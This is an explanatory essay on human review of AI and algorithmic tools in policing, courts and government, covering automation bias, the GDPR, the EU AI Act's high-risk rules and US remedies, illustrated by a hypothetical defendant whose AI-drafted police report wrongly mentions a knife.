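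Doctors who check AI-written text make mistakes similar to those of people who watch gauges, although the tasks differ. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained planted errors. The doctors sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unchanged. The experiment was small and the patients were fictional, so doctors in practice might take more care, or they might be busier and take less.

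### Objections to human oversight

Governments rely on human review anyway. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who also co-wrote the study of risk scores and government loans, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to overrule the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

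Green argues that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. The policies therefore fail to prevent harm and also cause it, by making a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using it and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public could review both. To produce that evidence for a drafting tool, a police department could plant plausible errors in drafts and count how many of them officers catch at their normal workload. If officers missed half, the department could no longer present their signatures as a safeguard.

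In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares an overseer who is blamed for a system's failure to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the overseer protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open. The control panel indicated only that the system had signalled the valve to close, and the operators believed it had closed. Early accounts put much of the blame on them.

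Dolan's officer could be in a similar position. Checking a shift's 30 drafts against 20 minutes of footage each would take ten hours. The police chief who set that workload made the error likely, but the officer's name is on the report. Elish's argument still allows for some operators being at fault, such as an officer who had an hour to spare and signed without reading.

### What a signer needs

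Dolan would be worse off if the signature were abolished, because a court would have no obvious person to question about a report that nobody had adopted. Similarly, naming one safety lead in teams of AI agents worked better than telling every agent that it was responsible.

The evidence is mixed on whether accountability makes people check more carefully. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel accountable, but this didn't significantly affect their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may just have been more careful people. In a later experiment with students, reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reduced errors by making participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push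 You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision didn't help.

This may be because the students expected to have to justify themselves afterwards, whereas a reminder has no consequences. If so, a signature will improve checking only when the signer has good reason to expect questions. Random checks of signed reports could create that expectation if somebody asks officers about the errors.

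The signer also needs time to check, evidence to check against, and authority to reject the draft. The overseers Green describes often lack time. They are on "a tight schedule" with many cases to review, Green says in Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025). The evidence available depends on the kind of document. An officer can compare a report with a recording, but a judge who sees a risk score can't yet observe whether the defendant will return to court. Green's objection therefore applies more strongly to human oversight of predictions than to human review of reports.

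It would also help if officers signed a more specific statement, such as "I replayed the guard's account from 9.14 to 9.22 p.m.", which someone can check against the log. "I have reviewed this report" can mean almost anything. The chief could also sign a statement of how much time officers get for each draft. If Dolan's officer had four minutes, the chief would then have to answer for that decision, and the officer would be less likely to take the blame for mistakes they had little time to catch.

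### When a machine decides alone

Adding a human reviewer can also take away a legal right. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them and are based solely on automated processing. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In cases of contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

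The word "solely" lets organisations avoid the rule by having a person approve whatever the computer produces. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no effective remedy, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the lender could say it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

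This ruling makes one form of agency laundering more difficult, but it would be hard to apply to bail. Judges in the Utah trial rejected the tool's advice so often that nobody could easily show they drew strongly on it. The GDPR also doesn't apply when police and criminal courts use personal data to deal with crime. A separate EU directive on law enforcement limits solely automated decisions in those cases, but courts may not interpret it the same way.

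In 2025 the court considered how much an organisation must explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by what is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer can see.

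An explanation like this would have helped Eric Loomis, who couldn't find out how COMPAS weighed his answers because that was a trade secret. For Dolan, it could be a single sentence saying that his risk score would have been low without the weapon charge. He would then know which fact to dispute. Such an explanation is less useful for a drafting tool, because knowing why a model confused two men doesn't help Dolan much once a recording shows that it did.

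### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and an organisation can't avoid them by adding a human reviewer. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, regardless of human involvement. The table combines the Act's list of high-risk uses with the Commission's examples for courts and law enforcement.

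| Area | High-risk | Usually not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Courts** | Drafting judgments or their reasons; suggesting how the law applies to the facts of a case | Transcribing hearings; polishing text a judge has written; making a timeline of the evidence |
| **Police and probation** | Estimating how likely a person is to reoffend; assessing whether evidence is reliable | Sorting past convictions and reports into a case file; scheduling patrols |
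| **Migration** | Lie detection; assessing the risk a person poses; helping to examine asylum and visa applications | Verifying travel documents |

If Dolan's county were in the EU, his risk score and the judge's draft order would come from high-risk systems. The tool that added the knife to the police report might not be high-risk, because the Commission's examples don't mention drafting such reports. The Commission accepts that a faulty court transcript could affect someone's fundamental rights, but still treats transcription as technical recording. It might take the same view of software that turns a body-camera recording into text, although a tool that also selects and summarises events is harder to describe that way. So the least regulated tool in the chain could create an error that the more regulated ones repeat.

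The Act also covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so it would probably not cover a scheme like Robodebt, which followed a rule that people had written.

**Duties.** The developer of a high-risk system, which the Act calls the provider, must assess its risks, document how it works, and design it to log events automatically and allow human oversight. An agency that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) notes that an organisation can become a provider by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. A European court whose staff drafted judgments with an ordinary chatbot might therefore take on the provider's much heavier duties.

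As written, these rules address several of Green's and Elish's concerns. The Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but in Skitka's experiment, awareness reduced only one of the two kinds of error. Six months is a short time to keep a log when an appeal can take longer, and a log of system events need not include the first draft or the edits.

**Explanation.** Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask an agency for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even when a human made the decision.

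An asylum applicant in an EU country could use this right to ask whether the official relied on an AI summary of her interview. If the summary had left out the police search of her sister's house, she would have a specific point to raise on appeal. But the agency would not have to change its decision. EU or national law can also restrict the right, and these restrictions may matter most in policing.

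The high-risk rules for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027. One reason was that the technical standards were not ready, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The first standard appeared in October 2026, and European standards bodies are still working on the rest.

Systems already on the market or in use before December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. In Soares's *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (2026), the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky calls this "a loophole" that encourages companies to release risky systems early. The loophole is smaller for courts and police because systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. But an agency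 that installs a tool in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before the rules apply.

It is unclear whether anyone can use the right to an explanation yet. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An agency could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then, so it doesn't yet have to explain anything under Article 86.

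### Who can put it right

An explanation would tell Dolan why he is in jail, but he also needs somebody to let him out, correct his file and perhaps compensate him. Different people and bodies can do these things. The table lists the obstacles he would face in the United States.

| Who answers | What Dolan might get | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| **The officer who signed** | An explanation under oath, or damages | An honest mistake is usually not enough to win a federal civil-rights claim |
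| **The police chief or district attorney** | A corrected file, or support for a new sentence | Prosecutors are immune from claims for damages over their work in court |
| **The county** | Compensation, and a change that protects other people | He must usually show that a county policy or custom caused the violation |
| **The software company** | Perhaps a share of a settlement, and a repaired product | He has no contract with the company, which told officers to check every draft |
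| **The sentencing or appeal court** | A new sentence, or release | He must show that the judge relied on something false, and meet the deadlines |

Only a court can change Dolan's sentence, and he could win there without establishing who wrote the false statement in the report. In *Townsend v. Burke* (1948), the US Supreme Court set aside the sentence of a man who had no lawyer because it rested on materially untrue assumptions about his criminal record. Dolan's order cites his "use of a knife" as a reason for jail, but the recording shows that his friend held it. He would need the recording and the order, but not the first draft. The officer's signature, the model version and the edit history would make little difference.

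Defendants in two of the court cases described earlier also won reversals that did not depend on proving AI had caused the outcome. Kyle Kjoller won a new bail hearing in Nevada County on grounds unrelated to the invented citations, and Gabriel Horcasitas got his Arizona sentence thrown out without proving that the AI video had lengthened it.

Dolan's case would be much weaker if the judge had read about the knife but not mentioned it in the order. Like Loomis, he would then have to prove that something in the file had influenced the judge. Judges' written reasons are therefore at least as important for reversing a decision as a record of who wrote the police report. Dolan's guilty plea may also limit his right to appeal, as plea agreements often do.

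Under another Supreme Court decision, *Heck v. Humphrey* (1994), people who sue an officer or county generally can't win damages that would imply their conviction or sentence was invalid until a court or other authority has set it aside. Even then, they can't sue the judge for damages over a judicial decision.

The software company is hard to hold liable in Europe as well. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, but it provides compensation only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not for time wrongly spent in jail. Beckers and Teubner's enterprise liability would help more, because it would not require Dolan to show who erred. An agency can also put pressure on its supplier through the contract, for example by requiring it to report known faults and share the cost of compensation. These measures would not get Dolan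 out of jail, but they could stop the same fault from harming later defendants.

Even after a new sentence, the mistaken reference to a knife would remain in Dolan's other records until the agencies that hold them corrected it. A log of who received each copy would be very useful, because someone could trace the error forward to those recipients as well as back to its author.

Speed matters too, because Dolan could finish a short jail term before an appeal court hears his case. In federal courts, a judge must already rule on any disputed part of a presentence report or decide that it will not affect the sentence. A county could require that when a defendant disputes a fact in an AI-assisted police report and a recording could settle it, someone other than the signing officer must play the relevant part before sentencing. Dolan told the probation officer that he never had a knife, and under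 this rule a few minutes of listening could have removed the claim that he did from the file before the judge read it.
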